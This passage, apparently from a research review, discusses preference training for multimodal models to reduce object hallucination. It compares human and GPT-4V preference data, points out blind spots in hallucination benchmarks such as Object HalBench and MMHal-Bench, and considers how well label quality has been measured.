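Neither source was consistently better, and the human preferences didn't clearly help on two of the three tests. The second column covers only 300 captions and the third only 96 questions, so most of the differences could be due to chance. The responses also differed, since VLFeedback compares several models of varying ability, while LLaVA-RLHF compares two answers from the same model. Still, similar results are to be expected, because GPT-4V agreed with people on VLFeedback's pairs about as often as people agreed with each other. Some researchers now use both kinds of data, as in *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026).

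Training a model to copy a better model's answers can make it less accurate. When Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Muffin on GPT-4V's answers, the share of Muffin's answers with an invented object rose from 34% to 45%, although GPT-4V's own rate was 23%. Sun and colleagues suggest this might happen because training answers written by people or other models can include details that the student model can't make out in the image, so copying them teaches it to guess. Corrections avoid this problem because they start from the model's own mistakes.

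### Blind spots in the tests

Object HalBench relies on COCO's labels, so, like POPE, it can count a hallucination as correct when COCO's annotators made the same mistake. It also covers only COCO's 80 kinds of object, so mentioning a lamp that isn't in the image doesn't affect a model's score.

Human evaluation doesn't entirely solve this. In *RLHF-V*, humans both corrected the training responses and marked the hallucinations afterwards. If annotators tend to overlook a certain kind of mistake, they won't correct it in training or count it in the test.

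Automatic grading adds uncertainty. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people in 94% of cases about whether an answer to MMHal-Bench contained a hallucination. Yu and colleagues found GPT-4's grading unreliable because the reference texts leave things out, so they used human graders instead. For LLaVA-1.5 7B before any preference training, Qiu and colleagues reported a hallucination rate of 57% using GPT-4 as the grader, while Pesaran zadeh and colleagues reported 65% using GPT-4o. This gap is larger than the improvement either group's method achieved on the benchmark (7 and 6 percentage points). Scores should therefore be compared only within a study.

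### The effect of better labels

None of the comparisons above isolates the effect of label quality. *RLHF-V* changed the responses along with the task, and *LPOI* changed the images while keeping the preferences. Researchers could measure how much the quality of human judgments matters by training the same model several times on the same pairs of responses and changing only the labels, such as using one set from hurried single annotators and another from a careful panel.

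Qiu and colleagues come nearest to measuring the harm done by wrong labels. They sorted their machine-made pairs into four groups by how close the two responses seemed, then trained a separate model on each group. They report that training on the closest pairs didn't reduce hallucination the most, and attribute this to pairs in which the "rejected" response was actually correct. The results depend on how they measured closeness, though. When they used LLaVA's probabilities, the second-closest group gave the lowest hallucination rate on Object HalBench (42.3%, compared with 46.7% for the closest). When they used CLIP, the closest group did best, at 41.3%. The groups also differ in how difficult their pairs are, so the experiment can't measure how much harm the wrong labels do.
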